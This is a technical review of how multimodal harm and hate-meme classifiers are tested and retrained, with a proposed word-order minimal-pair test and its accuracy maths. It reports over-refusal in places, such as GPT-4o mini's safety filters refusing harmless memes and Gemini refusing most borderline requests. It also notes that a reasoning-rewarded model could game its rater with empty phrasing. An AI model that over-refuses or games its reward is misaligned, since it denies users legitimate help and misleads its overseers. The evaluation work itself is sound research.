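| OpenAI's moderation service | Not tested | Not tested | 16.4 | 96.5 |

Llama Guard 4 labelled almost everything safe, which explains its near-perfect score on the safe sets. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most unsafe sets when it received the pictures separately, but it also flagged about a third of the safe ones. Merging the pictures made Claude and Gemini miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms, much as a higher threshold for flagging would. GPT-5.4 missed more harm and raised more false alarms, so for that model merging seems to have removed useful information.

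The commercial models had an advantage because Lv and colleagues used the same three models to check the data. When all three gave a set the same label, the researchers adopted it, so the models could hardly be wrong on those sets. The format may also have put Llama Guard 4 at a disadvantage, since its predecessor judges conversations and a set of pictures without words is an unusual input for such a classifier. The table is good evidence that Llama Guard 4 misses this sort of content, but weaker evidence of how far ahead the commercial models are.

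### Missed harm and false alarms

A classifier that flags too much can have the same accuracy as one that flags too little. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) separated the two errors for text classifiers with 29 functional tests, each checking one ability. They chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts. The other 11 contain harmless texts, each made by changing a hateful one as little as possible, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants".

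Google's Perspective classifier caught 98.6% of the texts that openly expressed hatred of a group. But it correctly labelled only 3.8% of harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. It also flagged most texts that quoted hate to condemn it. These errors suggest that it relied on the hateful words. Another commercial filter, SiftNinja, labelled 96.2% of the negated sentences correctly, but only because it flagged very little, including just 7.9% of the openly hateful texts.

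Bhaskar and colleagues applied this approach to memes in their FBHM dataset. They designed 500 base memes to test 25 functions, including sarcasm, visual metaphor and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). They made ten versions of each meme, changing only the group it refers to. All ten versions have the same correct label, so they test whether a classifier treats groups consistently. They don't test whether it notices a change in meaning, and a classifier that labels every meme hateful would be perfectly consistent.

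Models not trained on FBHM had macro-F1 scores between 41 and 52. Bhaskar and colleagues call this nearly random, but the models erred in different ways. Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so labelling every meme hateful gives a macro-F1 of 40.0 and an accuracy of 66.7%. Pixtral, an open model, had a macro-F1 of 41.5 and an accuracy of 65.4%, so it must have labelled nearly everything hateful. GPT-5-mini, with a macro-F1 of 50.2 and an accuracy of 58.4%, was closer to random guessing and must have often flagged harmless memes and missed hateful ones. Models repeatedly flagged counterspeech, a weakness HateCheck had also found in text classifiers, and missed memes that used sympathetic wording to demean a group.

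A filter that reacts to the image or the text alone can also cause false alarms. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set, and it refused 144 of them. When they sent only the images from those 144, it refused 72. They attribute the other 72 refusals to the text and conclude that separate image and text filters block memes before the model can process the combination.

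Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone, so their experiment doesn't establish that the text caused the refusals they attribute to it. The combination may have caused some of them. The image-only request also still contained the words printed on the images, unless someone removed them. To separate the possible causes, the researchers would have to send the text alone and the picture without its words, and repeat each request in case refusals vary by chance.

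GPT-4o mini also wrongly flagged 104 harmless memes and missed 12 hateful ones. False alarms were clearly the more common error, but the exact error rates are uncertain because these results cover 487 memes even though the paper describes them as excluding the refusals.

Instructions can change the balance between the two errors. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to avoid harm, it refused 90.8% of unsafe requests, but also 62.4% of borderline ones. When they told it to be helpful, the figures fell to 53.9% and 10.4%. They interpret this as the model becoming less cautious without getting better at telling unsafe requests from borderline ones. The other model they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, doesn't fit that interpretation. When they told it to be helpful, it made more of both errors, refusing fewer unsafe requests (57.5%, down from 71.2%) and more safe ones (22.7%, up from 12.9%).

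### Different words leave a way out

None of these tests builds its pairs by putting the same words in a different order. A classifier that ignores word order could therefore do well on any of them:

| Test | What changes within a pair | What it scores | How a classifier could succeed without using relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU | It has no pairs | Harm labels | Recognise unsafe text |
| H-VLI | It scores single items | Harm labels | Recognise AI-written captions, if they go with certain labels |
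| MuPHI | The text | Harm labels | Recognise the style of the harmless texts |
| MiSCHiEF's safety set | One detail in the caption and the picture | Matching | Detect the new object |
| FBHM | The group, but not the label | Harm labels | Learn which words and images go with each label |
| Safe Alone, Unsafe Together | It scores single sets | Harm labels | Learn which objects tend to appear in harmful sets |

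The low scores are still evidence of shortcuts. Models did much worse on VLSU when neither input was unsafe by itself, gave both members of most MuPHI pairs the same label, and flagged counterspeech in FBHM. Each result could have another explanation, such as the small number of VLSU items or unusual meme formats, but a tendency to judge posts by their parts would explain all three. The severity of the problem varies by model, as GPT-5.5's results on MuPHI and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on sets of pictures show.

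The tests do not show whether a classifier uses the roles that word order expresses. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, can still combine image and text in complicated ways. For instance, it can learn that "million bucks" is suspicious next to a machine full of banknotes. It can also label both members of a MuPHI pair correctly, because their texts contain different words. But it must fail on any pair that keeps the picture and only reorders the words.

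A good score on pairs with different words cannot replace such a test, because a model can do well on those pairs and poorly on the test. SigLIP-2, for example, detected changed actions but not swapped roles.

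## A word-order test of a harm classifier, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a test of harm classifiers that keeps the picture the same and changes only the order of the words. About a dozen searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found none, though they may have missed one.

The closest existing test is *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), which asked 17 models who did what to whom in short violent videos. Some of the wrong answers swapped the aggressor and the victim. The best model got 47% of the questions right, while people got 83.5% of a sample right. The questions are about what happened, not whether a video breaks a rule, so a test of harm classifiers has to add a policy and harm labels. Most of the other parts already exist in published tests, and the steps below combine them.

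### Choose a relation that decides the label

Whether a sentence is abusive often depends on who does what. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, checked two samples of 200 abusive sentences and found that the group under attack performed the action in 80% of one sample and 84% of the other. They also asked crowd workers to write sentences that portray an invented people as wrongdoers, and in 96% of these the invented people performed the action.

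However, swapping the subject and object of such a sentence may not change its label. If "group A terrorises group B" is hateful, "group B terrorises group A" may be just as hateful towards the other group. It is easier to make the labels differ if the picture shows who does what and the text expresses support for one side.

Here is an invented item for a policy that bans praising an attacker or mocking a victim. One picture shows a person in red kicking a person in blue, and the other shows the person in blue kicking the person in red.

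| | "the one in red is a hero and the one in blue is a coward" | "the one in blue is a hero and the one in red is a coward" |
|---|---|---|
| Red kicks blue | Breaks the policy | Allowed |
| Blue kicks red | Allowed | Breaks the policy |

Each picture and each text appears in one harmful post and one harmless post, so neither the picture nor the text alone predicts the label. Adding separate image and text scores cannot reproduce this "both or neither" pattern.

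The same layout works for the target of an attack. For example, a meme might have two panels, one showing a traffic jam and the other newly arrived immigrants. The caption "I love the top one and hate the bottom one" is hateful if the immigrants are at the bottom and harmless if they are at the top. Swapping "love" and "hate" reverses both labels.

The test can also check whether a classifier can tell a post that endorses hate from one that reports it. In the first picture, a woman puts up a racist poster while a man tears one down. "I think she is right and he is wrong" endorses the poster, and "I think he is right and she is wrong" condemns it. In the second picture, the man and woman swap roles, so each sentence takes the opposite meaning. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) points out that classifiers that miss this relation can remove replies that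 oppose hate. It also warns that people can quote hateful language to disguise their own views, so test makers should avoid quotations whose purpose is unclear.

The items should cover several groups of people. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models had balanced accuracies between 95.3% and 96.6% on Röttger and colleagues' HateCheck test. One of them, Hy4, still missed 32 hateful texts about women but flagged the same sentences when they were about any other group.

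### Write texts with exactly the same words

Swapping the subject and object of an English sentence often requires changing word forms too, such as "he" to "him" or "is" to "are". *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) avoids this by swapping a subject and an object only if neither is a pronoun, both are singular or both plural, and neither is part of a compound or a full name.

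Capital letters and punctuation can also reveal the word order. A model may treat "Red" and "red" as different words, and many models encode a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space. Both texts should therefore begin with the same word and use the same capitals and punctuation, as in the example about the kick. A short program can check that the two texts match by counting the words, or the model's tokens, in each.

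Each text also needs a control that changes the order but keeps the meaning, such as "the one in blue is a coward and the one in red is a hero". *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) lists both kinds of change in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Swapping the names in "Shannon is proposing to Samantha" changes the meaning, but "Christian remembers Alyssa" means the same as "Alyssa is remembered by Christian".

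Without this control, a classifier could pass by following whichever person the text mentions first. Abtahi and Maksud (2026) found what looks like this shortcut in *ROLECUE*, where they asked models whether a sentence matched a picture of one person acting on another. Qwen2.5-VL-32B could tell who was acting in 99.4% of the pictures. But when German sentences began with the person being acted on, it judged only 18.8% of the matches correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

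### Make pictures that differ in who does what

Abtahi and Maksud's pictures are a good model for the images. They generated 192 scenes of a person in red and a person in blue, covering 12 actions such as kicking, pushing and dragging. For each action, the person in red acts in half the pictures, and the person acting stands on the left in half of them, so neither colour nor position shows who is acting.

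Some actions are unclear in a still picture. InternVL3.5-8B identified the chaser in only 6.2% of the chasing scenes but was 99.4% accurate on the other 11 actions. A photograph of two people running may not show who is chasing whom, so a test maker should leave such actions out.

Another option is to edit one picture into the other. *SafetyPairs* uses image-editing models to change only the features that matter to a safety policy, which changes the picture's label. Editing usually leaves traces, but a classifier can't use them to tell harmful posts from harmless ones here, because the edited picture appears in one of each.

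### Have people label all four posts

The annotators need a written policy that states its exceptions, for example whether praising self-defence is allowed, because small differences in definition can change the label. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset separately for rude tone and for intolerant content. The two labels differed for 19% of the memes, so a policy against rudeness and a policy against intolerance would require different decisions on those memes.

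Annotators also need training. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, two experts agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for tone and 0.78 for content), but their agreement with a trained non-expert was only 0.37 to 0.42. For the original dataset, Kiela and colleagues trained annotators for four hours and then gave them feedback on three practice rounds.

Each annotator should see only one post from each item, because the contrast between versions would reveal which answer the test maker wants. With 200 items, 20 annotators could work in four groups of five, with each group labelling a different version of every item. Each person would label 200 posts, giving 4,000 labels in total.

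Röttger and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of its five annotators agreed with the intended label. Only 22 of 3,901 texts missed that threshold, but they also removed the 151 others made from the same templates to keep every group of people equally represented. In a two-by-two test, the whole item should be dropped if one of its posts is disputed, because the contrasts need all four labels.

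Asking a separate question about the picture alone helps show where people disagree. Baker and colleagues' annotators disagreed about who was the aggressor and who was the victim in fewer than 5% of the cases they cross-checked. They settled these disagreements by asking who started the action and who it was done to, and left a detail out if they still couldn't agree. If people can't agree on who is kicking whom, the test maker should replace the picture.

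Removing disputed posts makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it makes the test easier than real moderation. The test maker should report how many posts they removed and which relations those posts tested.

### Compare the classifier's answers

The four posts form two same-image pairs, in which only the order of the words changes, and two same-text pairs, in which only the picture changes. The classifier labels each post separately, using the same threshold for all four. The table shows the highest scores that limited classifiers could reach and the average score from coin flips.

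| Classifier | Same-image pairs right | Same-text pairs right | Items with all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the picture | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores the text | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores word order | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Adds an image score and a text score | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each post | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

A text-only classifier that is sensitive to word order can get 50% of same-image pairs right. For example, it might always flag the text that calls red a hero, which is right for one picture and wrong for the other. An additive classifier can get one pair of each kind right in every item, but its fourth label must then be wrong, so only the score for all four posts rules it out.

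Classifiers that ignore the text and those that ignore only its order have the same limits on this test, because every text in an item contains the same words. The test maker can distinguish them by adding a few plainer posts, such as the same picture with "this attack was great" and with "this attack was awful". A classifier that labels both correctly is using the text and can apply the policy to an easy case. If it misses the open praise, its failures on the reordered texts are weak evidence that it ignores word order.

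If the classifier is a generative model that can still answer questions, testers can also ask it who is acting in the picture and, separately, who is acting according to the sentence. Abtahi and Maksud asked each model both questions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99.0% of the picture questions correctly and made no mistakes on Japanese sentences that named the acting person first. But when it had to judge whether those sentences matched the pictures, it was right only 63.3% of the time. The model could work out each fact separately but often gave the wrong answer when it had to compare them. A bias towards one answer may account for part of that gap.

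### From item accuracy to pair accuracy

Let p be the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags and q the share of harmless posts that it leaves alone. In a set of pairs with one post of each kind, item accuracy is the average of p and q. Pair accuracy, r, is the share of pairs with both labels right, and it lies within these bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q)

The upper bound holds because every fully correct pair includes a correctly labelled harmful post and a correctly labelled harmless one. The lower bound is reached when no pair contains two errors. Errors on harmful posts then affect a share 1 − p of the pairs and errors on harmless posts affect another 1 − q, for a total of 2 − p − q. That leaves a share p + q − 1 fully correct.

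A pair with both errors is a reversal, in which the classifier flags the harmless post and passes the harmful one. If v is the share of reversals, then

r = p + q − 1 + v

So for given values of p and q, pair accuracy rises with the number of reversals. A higher pair accuracy therefore does not always mean a better classifier, and the test maker should report all four outcomes.

The same bounds apply when the two members of a pair are questions. In the videos that came with a question about the aggressor and another about the victim, Baker and colleagues' models answered both correctly 22% of the time. They got only the aggressor right 28% of the time, only the victim 19%, and neither 31%. So p is 50% and q is 41%, and pair accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 41%. If the two answers were independent, it would be 20.5%. The models were barely more likely to identify the victim when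 they had identified the aggressor. (These figures are averages over models, so the relationship may differ within a single model.)

### An invented example with 200 pairs

Suppose a classifier labels 200 same-image pairs, each from a different item with the picture chosen at random. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 35% |
| Both flagged | 80 | 40% |
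| Neither flagged | 40 | 20% |
| Reversed | 10 | 5% |

The classifier flags 150 of the 200 harmful posts, so p = 75%. It does not flag 110 of the 200 harmless ones, so q = 55%. Item accuracy is 65%, but pair accuracy is only 35%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. With these values of p and q, pair accuracy must be between 30% and 55%, and the reversals account for the 5 points above the minimum.

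An order-blind classifier would have a pair accuracy of 0%, so this one responds to word order. Reordering the text changed its answer in 80 pairs, 70 of them in the right direction. If the direction were random, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a billion tests. Pair accuracy also exceeds the 25% expected from coin flips by more than the margin of error.

But in 120 of the 200 pairs, or 60%, the classifier gave the same answer to both posts. If its answers were independent, these values of p and q would produce a pair accuracy of about 41%, higher than the actual 35%. This is probably because the classifier's answers depend mostly on the picture and the vocabulary, which the two posts share.

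A text-only classifier could reach about 50% on these pairs, so the 35% does not show that the classifier uses the picture. The same-text pairs are needed to test that. The 7-point margin is also not right for every test. If several pairs share a picture, the test maker should resample whole pictures rather than single pairs, as Abtahi and Maksud did.

### The threshold affects the result

A classifier that outputs a score gets a pair right only if its threshold lies between the scores of the two posts. Suppose the harmful and harmless posts score 0.80 and 0.70 in one pair, and 0.40 and 0.30 in another. The harmful post scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold of 0.50 gets neither pair right, and no single threshold gets both right.

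A classifier already in use should be tested at the threshold its operator uses. Otherwise, the test maker should choose a threshold using separate posts, because picking the best one on the test itself would inflate the score. Röttger and colleagues used a threshold of 50% for Perspective, which is easy to reproduce but may not be what a platform would choose.

It also helps to report how often the harmful post scores higher than its harmless partner. This figure doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 50%. Like group match, it can reveal sensitivity to word order that the predicted labels don't show, but it can't replace pair accuracy.

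A classifier that makes one kind of error far more often than the other can't do well on pairs. Herrmann and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 on the original hatefulness labels, and its rate of missed harm was 74 points higher than its rate of false alarms. If that gap held on a set of pairs, p, the share of harmful items the model flags, would be at most 26%. Pair accuracy would then also be at most 26%, however well the model understood the relations.

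### Why the score is not an error rate on real traffic

Half of the posts in this test are harmful, but only 5.8% and 5.0% of the tweets were hateful in the two collections that Röttger and colleagues used to train classifiers. The share of harmful posts also depends on where the classifier is used. Bhaskar and colleagues made 67% of their memes hateful, partly because human reviewers often receive posts that an automatic filter has already selected.

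Adjusting for the share of harmful posts isn't enough to predict how many of a classifier's alarms would be false on a platform, because most harmless posts there are nothing like the ones in the test. A holiday photograph with a friendly caption is much easier to label than a post that sides with the victim of an attack. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts were harmful. At the test's rates of p = 75% and q = 55%, the invented classifier would flag about 38 harmful posts and 428 harmless ones, so 92% of its alarms would be false. That prediction would be unfounded because it assumes the classifier would mislabel ordinary harmless posts as often as those in the test.

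People's accuracy on single memes also doesn't determine their accuracy on pairs. Kiela and colleagues' trained annotators labelled 84.7% of single memes correctly. If they were equally accurate on hateful and harmless memes, their pair accuracy could be anywhere from 69.4% to 84.7%. A classifier's pair accuracy should therefore be compared with that of people who labelled the same pairs and had no part in setting the correct labels.

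A high score is also limited evidence, because a classifier that passes the test on kicks and posters may still fail on threats or on pictures with five people.

To estimate an error rate, an operator needs a random sample of the posts the classifier receives, labeled under the same policy. Annotators could also mark the posts whose label would change if two people traded roles. If only one post in 1,000 is of this kind, even a pair accuracy of zero would have little effect on the overall error rate, though anyone who noticed the weakness could write more such posts.

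## Training models to use relations

A developer whose classifier fails a minimal-pair test can retrain it. Most retraining methods raise scores on the kind of test that inspired them, but the model may have learned either relations or a new shortcut. If the test resembles the training data, the developer can't tell from the score which it learned.

### How NegCLIP works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO photographs with added hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that closely resemble the right ones. Ordinary contrastive training rarely includes such close matches.

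1. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption. In a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water, the two animals might trade places.
2. CLIP finds the three most similar photographs for each photograph in the batch. One of them joins the batch, along with its own caption and a swapped version of that caption.
3. The model compares every image with every caption, including the swapped ones. A batch with N images has N true captions and N swapped ones.

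The training loss for image Iᵢ is then

−log [ exp(s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(s(Iᵢ, T)/τ) ]

where Tᵢ is the true caption, the sum runs over all 2N captions, and τ is a number that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. Ordinary CLIP training uses the same formula with only the N true captions. In the other direction, from captions to images, the loss covers only the true captions, because no image in the batch fits a swapped one.

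The training rewards the model for scoring Tᵢ above its swapped version on one image, but never includes an image that the swapped version correctly describes. A model could therefore satisfy this part of the loss by giving higher scores to captions that sound normal, regardless of the image. Many swapped captions do sound odd; swapping the verbs in the example, for instance, has the horse drinking the grass.

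These are the percentages of correct answers on ARO and on two ordinary tasks:

| Task | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO, properties | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| ARO, word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| ARO, word order, Flickr30k | 60 | 50 | 91 |
| Finding the right caption, COCO | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| Classifying objects, ImageNet | 75 | 74 | 72 |

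Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure the gain on relations (63% to 81%) from the model fine-tuned without hard negatives, but they measure the other gains from the original CLIP. The model fine-tuned without hard negatives, shown in the middle column, is the fairer baseline for every gain because it was trained on the same photographs as the model with them.

The relations score also doesn't show which relations improved. Accuracy on "wearing" rose from 47% to 99%, but a model can guess from the text alone that a man wears a shirt and not the reverse. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where the text gives no such hint, NegCLIP scored 50%. When each case is weighted equally, rather than each relation, NegCLIP scores about 55% on the 13 spatial relations and CLIP about 50%.

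Accuracy rose from 54% to 75% on "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". The new accuracies add up to 104%, close to the 100% expected from a model that always prefers to name the same kind of object first. This is only weak evidence of such a preference, because the two relations come from different pictures. Plain fine-tuning had already produced most of the change.

### The gains on other tests

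Hsieh and colleagues tested the method again by training several models in the style of NegCLIP, each with one kind of wrong caption. They scored each model on two tests that shared the same photographs and true captions. Simple rules produced the wrong captions in the older style of test, while ChatGPT wrote those in SugarCrepe.

| Wrong captions in training | Rule-made swaps | SugarCrepe swaps | Rule-made negations |
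|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| Swapped | 94.5 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Negated | 68.9 | 70.3 | 99.5 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 | 99.3 |

Training on swapped captions raised scores by 25.7 points on swaps generated by rules, but by only 5.4 points on SugarCrepe's swaps. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that earlier tests greatly overestimated the benefit, because the models had learned to recognise artefacts left by the rules. The last column supports this conclusion, as the model trained on negated captions became almost perfect at rejecting them but no better at swaps. We would expect this result if the model had learned that a caption containing "no" or "not" is always wrong.

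Even the 5.4 points may not reflect better use of the picture. The blind captioner that Udandarao and colleagues tested got about 77% of SugarCrepe's swaps right without any picture, slightly more than the model trained on swaps.

Tests with two images per item prevent that shortcut. *CompoSET* reports scores for NegCLIP, for the CLIP model it started from, and for CLoVe, another CLIP model trained with hard negatives. The first four rows are group scores, for which chance is 16.7%.

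| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLoVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CompoSET* | 4.4 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Winoground | 7.5 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| ColorSwap | 8.7 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| BiVLC | 47.2 | 55.3 | 48.3 |
| SugarCrepe | 78.6 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| SugarCrepe++ | 65.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

*CompoSET* compares NegCLIP's 7.0% with the 7.8% of a different CLIP model that wasn't trained with hard negatives, and concludes that the benefit of hard negatives doesn't carry over to edited images. But NegCLIP did improve on its own starting point in every test in the table. The gain on Winoground is only two items, though, and the gain on *CompoSET* is hard to interpret because a model could make the same gain without getting better at telling right pairings from wrong ones. By the formula for models with no preference for the right pairing, the score would rise from 4.4% to 7.0% if image and caption effects shrank from 2.5 to 1.9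 times the size of the interaction.

CLoVe has the highest SugarCrepe score of the 14 encoders with published results, but it scores well below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe++, a later version that adds reworded correct captions.

### Correct captions in different words

A reworded caption that is still correct is called a hard positive. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, give an example with a picture of brown grass. "Chestnut grass" also fits the picture, and "blue grass" doesn't. These are the similarity scores from three models:

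| Caption | CLIP | CLIP trained on hard negatives | CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| chestnut grass | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |
| blue grass | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |

After hard-negative training, the model correctly ranked the "brown" caption above the "blue" one, so it would pass a test with only those two captions. But the training also pushed the "chestnut" caption below "blue", even though chestnut is a shade of brown. The model seems to have learned to score any changed caption lower, regardless of what the change means.

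NegCLIP's training procedure has no step to check that a swapped caption is false, so it can turn "a cat and a dog" into "a dog and a cat" and train the model to reject a caption that is still correct.

To measure the problem, Kamath and colleagues took 56,191 existing items, each with one true and one false caption, and added a second true caption, called a hard positive. For about half, they reordered the true caption but kept each property with its object, so "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat". For the rest, they replaced a word or phrase with a hand-picked equivalent, such as "near" for "next to". A model passes only if both true captions score above the false one. People got 99% of the items right.

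Adding the hard positives lowered CLIP's score by 12.9%, and the scores of models trained on hard negatives by up to 38.7%. If these are percentage points, CLIP's drop is unremarkable, since the stricter rule alone lowers a random scorer from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 16.7 points. The 38.7% drop is much harder to explain by chance. A model that only recognised which caption was the original would fall from 100% to about 50%, and the 38.7% drop is about three quarters of that fall.

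Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on 591,753 sets of three captions: the original, a hard negative and a hard positive. The new model kept most of the gains on older tests and did better on hard positives. However, training on one type of hard positive, whether reordering or replacement, helped only with that type. A model that had learned to compare meanings should have improved on both.

When used as a test, hard positives expose a model that penalises any change, but not one that penalises implausible text. A model that ignores the image could pass the cat and door item by giving "the open cat" a low score for being implausible, so the test still needs a second image.

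### Detailed captions

*DreamLIP* changes the true captions and uses no hard negatives. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a generative vision-language model describe 30 million training images in detail. They split each description into sentences, most of which cover only part of the picture, and trained a dual encoder to match several of these sentences to the same image.

A second loss connects each sentence to a region. The model compares the sentence's vector t with the vectors of all the image's patches, keeps the patches that are similar enough, and averages them into a region vector v. For sentence j, the loss is

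−log [ exp(cos(vⱼ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₙ exp(cos(vₙ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum covers the regions that go with the different sentences about the same image. A sentence about a red tin therefore has to match the tin's region better than the region of the blue bottle beside it. A list of everything in the picture is not enough for that, which may be why the method helps with binding.

The evidence for colours is encouraging. On the colour swaps in *CompoSET*, DreamLIP did far better than the other encoders, but only about as well as chance. It scored 61.0% on ColorSwap, where the next best of the 14 encoders scored 45.0%. Different people built the two tests with different image generators, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain both results. DreamLIP's *CompoSET* score stayed between 13.1% and 14.2% as captions got longer, while most encoders lost two or three points.

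The gain doesn't extend to role swaps. This fits the explanation, because a loss that ties one sentence to one region gives a model little training in telling which of two people is kicking the other. But if the explanation is right, DreamLIP should also be better than other encoders at detecting swapped materials, and it wasn't. This may be because it detects materials poorly, since it also missed most changes to a single material.

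DreamLIP was also more accurate than CLIP at ordinary caption retrieval. It ranked the right COCO caption first for 58.3% of images, compared with 35.0% for a CLIP model trained on the same 30 million images with their original captions and 53.7% for one trained on 400 million images. *CompoSET* did not test the 30-million-image CLIP model, so it is unknown how much the captions and the region loss each contributed to colour binding.

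### Adding harmless twins to the training data

For harm classifiers, the closest equivalent of a hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. *Labels or Input?* (revised January 2026) describes generating 2,479 such examples from the Hateful Memes training data. A language model picked out memes in which only the caption was hateful. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a neutral caption for each one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a new meme with a similar background.

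The researchers trained each classifier with and without these twins. The best classifier, Qwen2-VL-7B, gained 1.7 points in F1 and 1.1 in accuracy when trained with them. Both changes are within the reported margins of roughly 1.7 to 1.9 points. The training set with twins was also about 16% larger, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

Three text-only models gained more in F1, between 2.5 and 5.4 points, although all three lost some accuracy. Better use of the image can't explain those gains. They are unsurprising given the selection, since a classifier can recognise a hateful caption and its neutral replacement without the picture. The twins may usefully make a classifier less likely to treat a particular group's appearance as a sign of hate, but they don't train it to recognise memes whose harm comes from combining image and text. The training set would need twins of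 multimodal hate to do that.

Neither kind of training did much for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Training with the twins raised its accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered its F1 from 63.8 to 62.0.

### Steering a model with 500 memes

Bhaskar and colleagues left their models' weights unchanged and adjusted the internal vectors instead, a method called activation steering. At each layer, they add a learned vector v to the model's internal vector h:

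h′ = h + c · α · v

The number α is learned separately for each layer, and c sets the overall strength. Training used 500 memes from the FBHM dataset, made from 50 base memes. It rewarded the correct label and pushed the steered model's answers towards those the unsteered model gives after seeing 32 labelled examples.

Steering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 on the other 4,500 memes from 46.0 to 72.8. Putting 32 examples in the prompt gave 48.7, and training small added matrices, a common lightweight form of fine-tuning, gave 46.6. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the fine-tuning score to underfitting, so better tuning might have raised it.

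A third of the test memes are harmless, which makes it possible to work out both error rates from the published accuracy and macro-F1. The approximate rates, before and after steering, are:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.0 → 72.8 | 71% → 83% | 78% → 38% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.5 → 58.1 | 97% → 74% | 98% → 58% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 46.8 → 52.5 | 75% → 98% | 80% → 86% |

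Only Qwen improved on both kinds of error. InternVL scored higher but also raised more false alarms, and ended up flagging nearly everything. Counterspeech remained a common false alarm after steering.

The training and test memes also come from the same designers and cover the same 25 functions, so a steered model could have learned which formats tend to be harmless. On the original Hateful Memes test, steering raised Qwen's macro-F1 by only 1.5 points, from 68.3 to 69.8. InternVL fell from 74.1 to 67.8 on a set of misogynistic memes, although Bhaskar and colleagues say that steering preserves performance on older datasets. They also chose the strength c separately for each dataset, whereas a deployed classifier would need one setting for all inputs.

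### Rewarding an explanation of the combination

The method that Saha and colleagues developed alongside MuPHI is the only one of the three that directly rewards a classifier for relating the image to the text. They first fine-tune a model on harm labels. The model then writes several answers for each meme, each with a description of the evidence, an inference and a verdict, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is

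R = R_label + λ · g · R_reasoning

R_label is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. R_reasoning comes from a separate language model that rates, among other things, whether the inference derives its meaning from the image and text together. The factor g reduces R_reasoning when the label is wrong, and λ sets its weight.

The rater gets the meme's text and the model's answer but not the picture, so it can't check whether the description is accurate. A model might earn points for phrases that only sound as if they connect the image and text.

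Saha and colleagues trained three models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. When the models were trained on MuPHI or one of two sets of memes about COVID-19 and politics, the method beat label-only fine-tuning in all 27 transfer tests. The gain was small, averaging 2.5 points of macro-F1, but unusually consistent. When the models were trained on Hateful Memes, their scores on that dataset rose by an average of 8.9 points, but seven of the nine transfer scores fell. Qwen2.5-VL gained 18.1 points on Hateful Memes but dropped from 66.5 to 49.6 on MuPHI. Saha and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes may be the cause.

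These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reasoning reward, because the baseline had no reinforcement learning. Saha and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in classification to the label reward, and the better explanations to the reasoning reward.

Pair accuracy rose by at most 5.4 points, and one of the gains is misleading. On pairs from Hateful Memes, Qwen2.5-VL's pair accuracy rose from 16.3% to 20.6%, but the share of reversed pairs, where both labels are wrong, rose from 2.2% to 10.3%. Its accuracy on the individual memes across all these pairs, calculated from these figures, fell by about 1.9 points. The model changed its label more often when the image changed, but often in the wrong direction.

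### How to judge a repair

A training method meant to make a classifier use relations should be tested against a control model with the same starting point, the same amount of training and the same data except for the change being tested. Otherwise, gains from extra data or training can be mistaken for gains from the method.

Both models should then be tested on pairs made by a different method from the training pairs. If a program made the training pairs by swapping nouns, people could write the test pairs, using a separate image for each arrangement and rewording some of the correct captions. New items from the same program are not enough, given the 94.5% result on rule-made swaps. Test-time matching, which trains a model on the test's own items, needs a second test for the same reason.

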